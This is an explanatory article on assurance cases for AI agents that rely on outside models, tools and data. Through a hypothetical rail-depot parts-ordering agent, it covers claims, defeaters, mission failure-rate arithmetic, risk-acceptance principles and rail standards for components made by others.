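# Arguing that an AI agent is dependable enough for its mission when it relies on outside models, tools and data

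## What an assurance case is and why agents are hard to argue about

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is acceptable safety. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil and military systems have required safety cases for decades. More recently, AI developers and researchers have begun to write them for AI.

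An AI agent is a model together with the software, memory and tools that let it pursue a goal over many steps. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for it, rarely makes all of those parts. It may rent the model from one company, call another company's booking service as a tool, and let the agent read data that neither company has checked. It then has to argue that the whole agent is good enough for the task, even though other organisations hold much of the evidence.

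*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim being supported.

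Suppose a rail operator wants an agent to book trains into a maintenance depot. One strand of its case, with invented figures, could read:

- Claim: the agent will not book out a train that the timetable needs that day.
- Context: one depot, one fleet, weekday bookings only.
- Evidence: in 2,000 trial bookings based on last year's records, the agent never did so.
- Argument: the trial bookings resemble the ones the depot will make, and the trials used the same model, tools and data feeds as the depot will.

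A reader can accept the evidence and still reject the claim if they doubt the reasoning that connects the two. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning is the weakest part of cases for agents. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that agents weaken eight assumptions behind them. Even if the tests are well run and the claims well written, the results can fail to show how the agent will behave in the field.

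### Origins, and the difference from a checklist

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Rail and offshore oil followed after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and, in 1988, the Clapham rail accident and the Piper Alpha platform explosion. By the late 1990s, *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield) also listed military systems among the fields that required them. The reform let operators choose how to meet the goal a regulator set, but required them to defend that choice. DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, uses a checklist instead. It lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, one of which is that each high-level requirement be accurate and unambiguous (Rushby, 2015, *On the Interpretation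 Of Assurance Case Arguments*). The developer produces evidence for each objective, but need not write down why meeting all 71 makes the software good enough. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) writes that guidelines of this kind essentially specify only the evidence, and that the chief novelty of the assurance case is the explicit argument.

The checklist method still has a good record in commercial aviation, where Rushby knew of no aircraft incident caused by a flaw in implementing the software. The record of safety cases is less certain. Habli and colleagues report that critics complain of a lack of robust evidence that safety cases are effective as regulation. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. But a checklist works only if the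 industry already knows what to put on it. Richard and colleagues describe the testing of frontier AI models as still largely ad hoc, with little grounding in standards, so the deployer of an agent has to supply the reasoning as well as the results.

### How to read a diagram

Many real assurance cases are free-form documents (Rushby, 2016), but engineers also draw them as trees, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the consultancy Adelard and City University in London.

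In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how lower claims together support the one above. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context and assumptions. A small hollow diamond beneath a claim means the writer has not yet argued for it. In the depot example, the claim would be in a rectangle at the top, with a hollow-headed arrow to the note about one depot and one fleet, and a circle below for the 2,000 trials. CAE uses fewer symbols and puts the argument in its own box between a claim and its support.

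The choice of notation matters little for judging a case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines GSN and states clearly that drawing an argument does not establish its truth. Drawing the argument does let readers point to the step they doubt.

### Warrants and defeaters

The step a reader doubts is often a warrant, which in an assurance case is the stated reason why a piece of evidence, or a lower claim, supports the claim above it. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work influenced the early design of GSN. Macmillan's *Identifying elements of an argument*, a textbook guide, explains Toulmin's warrants as the assumptions, stated or not, that underlie an argument, but an assurance case has to state them. The last line of the depot example contains two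 warrants: that the trials resemble real bookings, and that they used the same configuration.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) work through a step of this kind in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter assurance cases. To conclude that a test process is sound, they offer three lower claims: the means of judging the results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. Even if all three are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else can spoil a test. They therefore add a "side claim" that nothing else can, and this claim needs its own evidence. Their rule is that the lower claims should guarantee the upper one wherever possible, and that the writer must acknowledge any remaining gap.

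They are equally strict about evidence. A good result counts for little if a bad system would probably have produced it too. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a sound depot agent would pass all 2,000 trials with probability 0.95. If last year's records contain so few awkward days that a careless agent would pass with probability 0.90, the measure is about 0.03 and the trials are very weak evidence. If the trials were harder and a careless agent would pass with probability only 0.10, the measure would be about 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend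 using exact numbers. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high already help, because the writer has to imagine the claim being false to make them.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a warrant or a piece of evidence. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, take the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and challenge it with the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by their target, and the depot can supply an instance of each:

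| Kind of defeater | Target | Depot example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | During a pilot, the agent booked out a train that the timetable needed |
| Undermining | The evidence | The trial log left out every run that crashed |
| Undercutting | The inference | The depot will use a newer model than the trials did |

Usage varies (Bloomfield and Rushby count inadequate evidence as undercutting too), but it matters which part of the argument a challenge addresses. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people easily attack valid evidence when they actually object to how it is used. In the last row of the table, rechecking the trial results would not help, because they are correct but describe a different model.

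A writer can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, by changing the system or the case, or by openly accepting the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers have to look for defeaters, as they do for hazards, because the people building a case usually want it to succeed.

### Why dependability is wider than safety

What the top claim should be about is a separate matter, and for an agent with a job to do, safety alone is too narrow. The broader property is dependability. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined it as the ability to deliver a service "that can justifiably be trusted". They added a working test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes:

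- availability, or readiness to give correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo modification and repair.

If the depot agent stops and hands over to a person whenever it is unsure, and it is always unsure, it never books anything. The claim in the example, that it never books out a train the timetable needs, is then true, and a safety case built on that claim alone would pass the agent. But the agent is never available for its task, so the mission fails.

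Stopping may not even be safe. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fail-halt system, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, from a fail-safe system, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Whether a halt is minor depends on how the people around the agent respond. If the depot has come to rely on the agent and nobody notices that it has stopped, trains miss their inspections and the halt becomes a hazard.

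A mission may not need every attribute, so a sensible specification lists the ones it does need and the failure rates it can tolerate. The meaning of "safety" also varies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, observe that AI researchers use the word to cover many kinds of harm, whereas engineers of critical systems mean the harm a system may do to its environment.

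System A depends on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's, and Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. A deployer that calls a hosted model has accepted a dependence on it, even if no one has examined that dependence.

### Model, agent and deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels that help show what the deployer has accepted. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the software loop that runs them. The deployed system is one or more agents, the people who work with them, and the surrounding equipment and procedures. A different organisation usually holds the evidence for each level.

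| Level | Who usually holds the evidence | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer that trained it | Training data and methods, internal evaluations, known failures |
| Agent | Whoever assembled it, and the owner of each outside tool | Design, permissions, test logs, each tool's change history |
| Deployed system | The deployer | Hazard analysis, operating procedures, staff training, incident records |

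Evidence gathered at one level does not automatically support claims at the next level up. Safety concerns what a system does to its surroundings, and a general-purpose model has no particular surroundings until somebody installs it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with aviation, where the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies software only for its role on a particular aircraft. They conclude that the makers of a general model can hardly carry out the hazard analysis, and that the developers of each application must do it. Habli and colleagues find the same division in the literature. Work on frontier models is mostly about whether a model has dangerous capabilities, regardless of where it is used, while older work on AI safety cases starts from a defined purpose and setting. A developer's finding that its model cannot help build a weapon is useful to the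 public, but it is almost no evidence of how the model will handle the depot's bookings.

Each level also adds behaviour that tests of the level below will miss. Within an agent, each output becomes the next input, so the error rate for a forty-step task can't be simply derived from the error rate for single answers. An agent that keeps memories will be slightly different a month after it was tested, even if nobody has modified it. In the deployed system, staff also change how they work because the agent is there, for example by checking less or passing information differently.

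### What the deployer has to answer for

A bridge builder also depends on a steel supplier, but can test a sample and expect the beam not to change. An agent's deployer is in a harder position because of the model's training, the hosted service and the data.

An organisation that builds an agent on an outside model cannot inspect how the model came to behave as it does. The supplier seldom shows its training data, and access would only partly help, since developers themselves cannot yet explain in detail how a large model works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that assessors must therefore test the model from the outside, with random trials and deliberate attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this gives very low confidence by the standards of critical systems. Classical assurance expects near-complete understanding of any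 critical component, which they say people consider infeasible for AI. They therefore place less trust in the model and put simpler, better-understood mechanisms around it.

The deployer also cannot freeze a service that runs on someone else's computers. Once engineers have validated a design, a traditional safety case stays largely the same until the design changes. But Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers of proprietary language models may update them outside the system owner's control, sometimes without notice, so the case may describe a configuration that is no longer in use. The deployer may then be unable to show that "the software under test is the actual software", a routine claim in Bloomfield and Rushby's example.

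The depot also cannot vouch for everything the agent reads. Agents choose sources and tools while they work, so some of what determines their behaviour does not exist during testing. The depot can check its own timetable feed, but it cannot check in advance a supplier's bulletin that the agent will find next month and treat as current.

Any of these can break the depot's argument without changing the rest of the case. Suppose the supplier replaces the model. The claim is unchanged and the 2,000 trial results are still accurate, but the warrant that the trials used the same model is now false. Nobody at the depot will know unless the supplier announces the change or the operator can detect it.

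## State the claim and list what it depends on

Readers can judge a top-level claim only if they know what would disprove it. The claim "The agent orders spare parts reliably" doesn't specify which agent, which parts, for how long, or how many mistakes the agent can make and still count as reliable.

Consider a hypothetical logistics agent at a train maintenance depot. It runs on a language model that another company hosts. It reads fault reports and stock records, queries a parts supplier's online service, and orders the parts that the mechanics will need. It handles 200 tasks a day, one for each fault report, and the depot wants to use it for 90 days. With invented details, a testable claim about it could have these elements:

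- **System:** version 1.4 of the ordering agent, with the model version, instructions, tools and access rights listed in a dated configuration record.
- **Tasks:** decide whether each fault report calls for a part, and order the part if stock is short.
- **Conditions:** one depot, one fleet, one supplier, and no more than 200 reports a day.
- **Powers:** the agent may order listed parts up to £2,000 an order and refers doubtful cases to a human buyer. It may not order brake parts, change supplier or pay invoices.
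- **Period:** 90 days, or until something in the configuration record changes.
- **Criterion:** on average, at most 1 harmful order in 10,000 tasks and at most 1 harmful omission in 5,000.

The tasks, conditions and powers make up the mission envelope, and the claim does not apply outside it. The terms in the criterion also need to be defined in advance, so that the depot can't decide after each mistake whether it counted. A harmful order is one for the wrong part, quantity or date that costs the depot more than £1,000 or keeps a train out of service. A harmful omission occurs when nobody has ordered a needed part within four hours of the report and this has either of the same consequences.

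### Two schemes for setting the scope

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard top-level claim for the US Department of Defense: the system, within its defined scope and throughout its life, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The developer then has to define the scope, the outcomes and the unacceptable risks.

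Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, fix more of the form in advance. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a record for one deployed agent, and its claim is that the agent functions reliably within a boundary with four axes. They write the scope of a deployment *D* as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

*T* is the autonomy tier, from T0 to T4. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks a person for help when uncertain. At T4 it acts without approval and must be able to put itself into a safe state. The depot's agent belongs at T3. The tier depends on the evidence, so a deployment configured for T2 counts as T3 if logs show that people approve everything by reflex.

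*O* is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the setting where the system is meant to work. *A⁺* and *A⁻* are the actions the agent may and may not take, chosen from twelve classes ranging roughly from harmless to irreversible. An order that can be cancelled within an hour resembles the class of bounded transactions, while one that can't be cancelled is closer to a transfer of funds, so the supplier's cancellation terms affect how much power the agent has. *C* is the control envelope, the containment around the agent, such as spending caps, restricted credentials and approval steps.

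Each axis leads to a test the deployment can fail. The depot's claim about powers is false if the agent's login can order brake parts, even if the agent has never tried to. The claim about controls is false if the spending cap is in the manual but not in the running software.

| Element of the claim | Kapusta and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System and versions | Description and architecture, kept with the assurance plan | Model, software, tools, credentials, hosting, owner and date |
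| Tasks and conditions | "Defined scope", in the developer's words | Operational design domain |
| Powers | Part of the scope, with no set categories | Autonomy tier, permitted and prohibited actions, control envelope |
| Period | The system's whole life, with reassessment | A stated interval (one month in both worked examples) or until a material change |
| Criterion | Intended outcomes without unacceptable risk | Pass-or-fail conditions called floors, which good average results cannot offset |

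The financial scheme is better at describing what an agent can do. Hsu and colleagues note that in their worked examples, the statement of what the claim excludes is longer than the claim itself. For a crime-alert agent, the exclusions cover several kinds of money laundering, other countries and any loosening of the controls.

The defence wording accounts for the mission better. Kapusta and colleagues count damage to mission outcomes as a harm, alongside injury and damage to property. Hsu and colleagues also measure whether the agent completes its tasks, but they define reliability mainly as staying within limits, which an idle agent also does. A deployer can combine the two by using the defence sentence as the top claim and the four axes to define its scope. The deployer still has to supply the failure rates, because neither scheme sets them.

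### What a failure rate means over the whole mission

A rate of 1 harmful order in 10,000 tasks sounds low. But 200 tasks a day for 90 days makes 18,000 tasks, so the depot should expect 18,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.8 harmful orders. If each task carries the same independent risk, the chance of having none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^18,000 ≈ e^(−1.8) ≈ 0.17

The depot has about an 83% chance of at least one harmful order and a 27% chance of three or more. To have a 90% chance of none, it would need a rate of about 1 in 171,000, which is about 17 times lower than 1 in 10,000. The people who accept the claim should see these figures as well as the rate, since a manager who approves "1 in 10,000" may think the mission will probably finish without a harmful order.

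The chance of a clean mission also depends on whether harmful orders occur independently. Suppose they come in batches of ten, because a wrong entry in the parts list causes the agent to repeat a mistake until somebody notices. If the average stays at 1.8 harmful orders per mission, the depot should expect 0.18 batches, and its chance of a clean mission rises to about 84%. But if the mission goes wrong, ten bad orders arrive together. A depot that could absorb two scattered mistakes but not ten at once should therefore limit the size of a batch as well as the average.

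Harmful omissions need their own figure. At a rate of 1 in 5,000 tasks, the depot should expect 3.6 of them over the mission. Suppose the depot tells the agent to be more careful, and the agent refers so many tasks to the buyers that they fall behind. Harmful orders drop from 1.8 to 0.9, but omissions rise to 1 in 2,000 tasks, or 9 over the mission. A case that counted only harmful orders would show an improvement, even though total harmful events rose from 5.4 to 9.9.

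Railways face the same problem when they slow trains in extreme weather. RSSB, the British rail safety body, explains that lower speeds reduce the risk of derailment, but the delays crowd stations and lead to passenger accidents and assaults on staff.

### Choosing what counts as acceptable

The deployer has to defend the numbers in its criterion, and standards may not supply them. The railway standard *EN 50126-2:2017* gives methods for assessing risk but does not define targets for particular railway applications. Engineers have four well-known ways of deciding how much risk to accept.

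**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** As RSSB states it, this British principle requires the operator to adopt any measure that reduces a risk unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

The depot can borrow the ALARP test for its financial losses. Suppose a harmful order costs £2,000 on average and the expected loss is £3,600. A £500 software check for duplicate orders that prevents half of that loss would save £1,800, so the depot should add it. Having a buyer spend two minutes checking each of the 18,000 tasks would take 600 hours and cost £18,000 at £30 an hour, five times the most it could save. ALARP has no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the depot would have to argue that five to one is enough to justify leaving out the buyer's check. That would be much harder to justify if the harm were injury.

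ALARP is attractive because it requires continued improvement without requiring the impossible. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) defended it on these grounds against the European Commission's draft rule that developers reduce risks "as far as possible". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends it even for frontier AI, where the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear infinite and dominate an ordinary risk calculation. ALARP does not seem to solve that problem, since no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. The depot's losses are finite, but it can price only the measures it knows about, and the model's developer may have cheaper ones that it has not offered.

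Under the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), a new system must be at least as good overall as one that people already accept. French law now uses the near-identical GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "good". The *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from STRMTG, the state body that oversees the safety of guided transport, applies GAME to automated road vehicles. The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record and be comparable to the new one in function and operating conditions. The developer must identify every difference between the two systems and show that none lowers safety.

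The word "overall" allows a higher risk of one kind to be offset by a lower risk of another, within limits. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), which covers metros, trams and similar systems, does not let a developer offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with fewer accidents to individuals. A depot could adopt a similar rule, so that fewer scattered errors would not offset a new risk of ten wrong orders at once.

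The obvious reference for the depot is the buyers who do the job now. People readily understand the comparison, and the depot may already have the records. But if those records showed three harmful orders in the last 90 days, that count would be statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 per 90 days. The depot would need several such periods to establish a baseline. STRMTG also requires the reference to be of the same type as the new system, which a team of human buyers is not. Where no comparable system exists, French law allows a dedicated safety study instead.

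The baseline can also drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers variously compare their models with human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Risk across the field can then grow without any single comparison revealing it. The depot can avoid this by comparing every later version of the agent with the buyers' original record.

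**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** starts from the existing risk of death in the age group least likely to die. As *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) summarises it, a new technical system must not create a significant risk compared with the existing ones. MEM needs no earlier system for comparison, so it suits a new kind of transport. It has little bearing on late or surplus parts, because it concerns deaths. It would become relevant if the depot let the agent order brake parts, since a wrong part that passed inspection could kill someone.

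**Some industries set a numerical target.** Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A numerical target makes the claim easy to test and lets the deployer do the mission arithmetic above. But the evidence that a system meets the target may not be available, and a precise figure can hide weak assumptions. STRMTG considers a purely quantitative argument unsuitable for a whole transport system because too many factors interact, though it may suit a single function.

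These criteria work better together. The depot could use the buyers' record to set the maximum rates, and ALARP to decide which further measures to take once it has met those rates. It also has to decide who may accept the remaining risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that the public may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system, and that different outcomes may need different levels of sign-off. For instance, a depot manager might accept two surplus deliveries but leave a decision about brake parts to the railway's head of safety.

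### Sorting what the agent depends on

The claim also depends on everything the agent uses. Ziosi and colleagues find that there is no standard way to list an AI system's dependencies, or to say who is responsible at the points where they connect. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer, suggested in a consultation reply that such a list include models, tools, prompts, sources of retrieved information, permissions, stored memory, routes for delegating work and points where a person must give approval.

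Each item on the list belongs in one of three groups:

- **Assured:** the deployer has evidence, and an argument, that the item behaves as the claim requires. The spending cap can be in this group if the depot runs the purchasing software and has tested the cap.
- **Relied on but not assured:** the claim needs the item to work, but the evidence is missing or weak. The hosted model starts here, as does the supplier's ordering service.
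- **Out of scope:** no failure of the item could make the claim false. Invoice payment qualifies if the agent has no access to it.

An item is in scope if its failure could make the claim false, even if the deployer cannot get evidence about it. For example, if the supplier's service reports the wrong stock level, the agent may fail to order a part that the depot needs, so the claim depends on that service. The case should list every item in the middle group as an open assumption, which the deployer must support with evidence, contain by other means or accept as a risk. The deployer also has to list any conditions of use that a supplier sets for its component.

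It helps to record how the deployer knows each fact. Hsu and colleagues label every entry in a profile as measured, checked against the running configuration, taken from a document, vouched for by a named owner, or absent. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, built a prototype auditor that separates confirmed findings from risks and unknowns. When it could not inspect an agent's private configuration, it reported that the configuration could not be verified externally and listed the evidence needed to confirm it. They tested it on only six scenarios, which they wrote themselves, so the trial shows that the method is feasible but does not measure how many problems it would miss.

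For the hypothetical ordering agent, the dependency table could look like this:

| Part | Who controls it | What evidence the depot can get | How it can change unseen | What its failure does to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer | Published documentation, version name, the depot's own trials | The developer updates the model under the same name | The agent picks the wrong part, or refers too many cases |
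| Tools | The supplier (catalogue and ordering); the depot (purchasing software) | Interface documents, trial calls, tests of the spending cap | A quantity field switches from single items to boxes of ten | Orders are ten times too large, or never go through |
| Data | Mechanics (fault reports); stores staff (stock records) | Shelf counts, dates of last update, sample checks of reports | Staff take parts without recording it | The agent orders surplus parts, or leaves a train waiting |
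| Memory | The depot, or the host if it stores the memory | Saved copies, and a log of each addition | The agent stores a mistaken note during normal work | One error recurs in many orders |
| Hosting | The hosting company | Contract, uptime records, response times | The host lowers usage limits or moves the service | Reports pile up and orders go out late |
| People | The depot's managers | Training records, approval logs, test cases with planted errors | Buyers begin to approve referrals without reading them | Wrong orders get through, or nobody takes over when the agent stops |

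The fourth column needs particular care because an agent can get worse while appearing to work normally. Levy and Berger describe an agent that staff had built for sensitive work in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When somebody asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody knew. A deployer can ask the same questions about each row of the table and name the person who would receive the warning.

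### Filling the last column with a hazard analysis

People who fill in the last column from memory tend to list breakdowns and miss cases in which every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives them a more systematic way to search. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw who or what controls each process, and ask how each control action could lead to a loss. They consider four possibilities, which for "place an order" are:

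- the agent does not order a part that the depot needs;
- it orders a part that is wrong or unnecessary;
- it orders too late, or before a mechanic has confirmed the fault;
- it ends a repeat order too soon, or lets it run after the need has passed.

They then look for causes of each failure throughout the system. The agent might fail to order a needed part because the model mistakes the fault report for a duplicate, or because the supplier's service returns an empty list when it should return an error. The stock record might show two parts on the shelf that mechanics have already used. A note in the agent's memory might wrongly mark the part as discontinued, the host might be limiting requests, or the agent might have referred the case to a buyer who is on leave. This one failure has a possible cause for each of the six rows, and the absent buyer could cause it even if all the software worked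 correctly.

The search can also turn up a dependency that the depot left off its list. For example, late orders might trace back to the program that starts the agent each morning.

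## See how rail certification accepts components made by others

A railway buys its signalling from several manufacturers and cannot redo the safety analysis of every part. Under European rail standards, each manufacturer therefore writes a component safety case, a safety case for a part that others can use in the case for a whole system. The standards were developed for the problem the depot has with its model and its supplier's ordering service, where the claim relies on something that another organisation controls, although they do not apply to an agent that orders spare parts.

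### The standards and their current editions

Three standards divide up the work:

- **EN 50126** covers the railway system as a whole. It sets out how to analyse risks, derive safety requirements and share them among subsystems. Both of its parts date from 2017, and EVS (2024), the Estonian standards body, lists Part 2 with an amendment from December 2024.
- **EN 50129** covers electronic signalling systems and the contents of their safety cases. The newest edition is CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), which the European electrotechnical standards committee published in May 2026. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. According to EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), a catalogue entry, projects can still use the 2018 edition to show conformity with EU rail law.
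- **EN 50716** covers software. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) replaced EN 50128 and its counterpart for trains, EN 50657. National bodies had to withdraw conflicting standards by 30 October 2026, so new projects should no longer cite EN 50128.

NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch publication of the 2018 edition of EN 50129, contains the rules on reusing components made by others. CENELEC does not list these rules among the significant changes for 2026.

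### Three tiers of safety case

EN 50129 has three tiers of safety case. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains them using the equipment on one group of lines in Wales.

| Tier | What the case argues | Example from the Welsh lines | Rough equivalent for the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A reusable product meets a stated safety target | The subsystem that stores temporary speed restrictions | The hosted model, or the supplier's ordering service |
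| Generic application | A set of products meets a target in one type of use | That subsystem together with the other signalling computers | An ordering agent that a company sells to many depots |
| Specific application | One installation is safe, in its design and as built | The signalling on the Cambrian lines | The agent at this depot, with its own stock records and staff |

In the two generic tiers, one authority can rely on another's approval without assessing the product again, which is called cross-acceptance. A specific case concerns one site, so it can't be cross-accepted.

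A product's case supports a higher one in six steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes the product's version and writes its case. The case covers quality management, safety management and technical evidence. It concludes that the product is adequately safe if users meet its application conditions.
2. An independent assessor examines the product and its case, and reports.
3. The author of the higher case names the exact version of the product and refers to the product's case. The author need not copy the evidence, but the assessor of the higher case must have access to it.
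4. The author goes through the product's application conditions and shows that the new system meets each one, or passes it on to the next user.
5. The author analyses what the product's case could not cover, such as the connections between products. A part with weaker assurance must not be able to make the whole system less safe.
6. When a product changes, the author reissues the case with a record of the full configuration, including the old and new versions of whatever changed.

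### Application conditions

An application condition is a requirement that a component's supplier sets and its user must meet for the component's safety claim to hold. EN 50129 calls it a safety-related application condition. The supplier must write one whenever it finds a hazard that the component cannot fully control by itself. Each condition must be linked to at least one hazard. If nobody can find a hazard to link it to, either the requirement is not a safety condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete.

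A condition also needs a unique identifier and a named receiver, such as the installer or the maintenance team. The receiver must be able to understand it without reading other documents. NEN's text includes a template with seven fields. Suppose the depot's parts supplier sells some items in boxes, and uses the template for its ordering service:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ORD-07 |
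| Title | Pack size |
| Origin | Supplier's analysis of its ordering interface |
| Hazard | An order is many times too large |
| Receiver | Whoever configures the software that places orders |
| Text | The calling software shall read the pack size before it sets a quantity |
| Verification | Trial orders for parts sold singly, in tens and in fifties |

A software company that builds the ordering agent can close this condition by adding the pack-size check and citing a test of it. If the company leaves quantity settings to each depot, it has to pass all or part of the condition on to the depots in its own list of conditions. Each depot, as the final user, then has to meet it in daily operation.

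Departing from a condition takes more work. EN 50129 provides only for meeting a condition or passing it on. The validator, who checks that the finished system meets its safety requirements, must record and justify any non-compliance. A depot whose software can't read pack sizes might instead block every part that the supplier doesn't sell singly. It would then have to argue that this controls the hazard linked to the condition, because an order for parts sold singly can't be multiplied by a pack size. If the supplier had not named the hazard, the depot would not know what its alternative had to prevent.

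A lost condition may cause no visible fault for a long time. Suppose the software company closed ORD-07 with a test of version 1.3, and a programmer removed the check while rewriting the agent for version 1.4. The supplier's case is still correct, and the agent still passes any trial that uses only single parts. But nothing controls the hazard, and the first order for a boxed part may be ten times too large. NEN's text warns of this error, in which people wrongly believe they have applied a condition.

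Long lists make such losses more likely. The standard discourages conditions that merely describe the product, that better design could have removed, or that users cannot reasonably apply. It also says that more generic products usually need more conditions, because their makers know less about how people will use them. A general-purpose language model would be an extreme case.

Other industries have similar arrangements. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a supplier provides a safety manual that describes the component's functions, known failures and limits of use. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has the "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier records its assumptions about the part's safety requirements and surroundings, and the vehicle maker must check that they hold for the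 actual vehicle. If they don't, someone must change the part or the vehicle and analyse the effect.

### Hazard rates and integrity levels

Each component also needs a safety target. Engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which a hazard may occur, for the whole system and then divide it among the components.

For the European Train Control System, RAIB quotes a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour per train. The hazard is that a train goes faster or further than is safe. European rules allotted 10⁻⁹ per hour to the equipment on board and the same to the equipment beside the track:

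10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

If 1,000 trains each run for 5,000 hours a year, this allows one such event in about 100 years.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, because at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour a single failure would take over 100,000 years to appear on average. Software adds another difficulty because its faults are systematic, meaning that they are in the specification or the code from the start, rather than caused by wear, and recur whenever the same conditions arise. Rail engineers therefore convert the target into a safety integrity level (SIL), which determines how rigorously they must develop the component. SIL 4 corresponds to rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Each lower level allows ten times as many, down to SIL 1 at between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. A fifth level, Basic Integrity, covers less demanding functions.

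EN 50716 sets out suitable techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), but CENELEC states that even these cannot guarantee the absolute safety of software. A SIL 4 label is therefore evidence of how people built a program, and a deployer cannot obtain one for a bought model just by testing it. The deployer also cannot assign a level to a person who checks the model's work, because EN 50126-2 does not allow integrity levels for non-electronic functions.

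### Using products that nobody built for rail

Rail projects also use ordinary operating systems, screens and network equipment. EN 50716 permits pre-existing software, which includes off-the-shelf programs, open-source programs and older programs that do not follow the rail standards, subject to specific requirements. If a complete system already meets another safety standard, its user can trace the existing evidence and close any gaps. For SIL 1 and above, an independent assessor must confirm the result.

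Equipment that performs only part of a safety function may arrive with much less evidence. EN 50129 lets the project treat it as a black box, if the engineers take these steps:

1. Obtain a minimum set of facts: its functions, interfaces, constraints, failure rate and conditions of use.
2. Record the equipment as part of the system and control its configuration.
3. Identify the dangerous ways it can fail, as seen from outside.
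4. For each dangerous failure, show that it cannot credibly happen, provide a full safety demonstration for the equipment, or have something outside it force a safe state in time.
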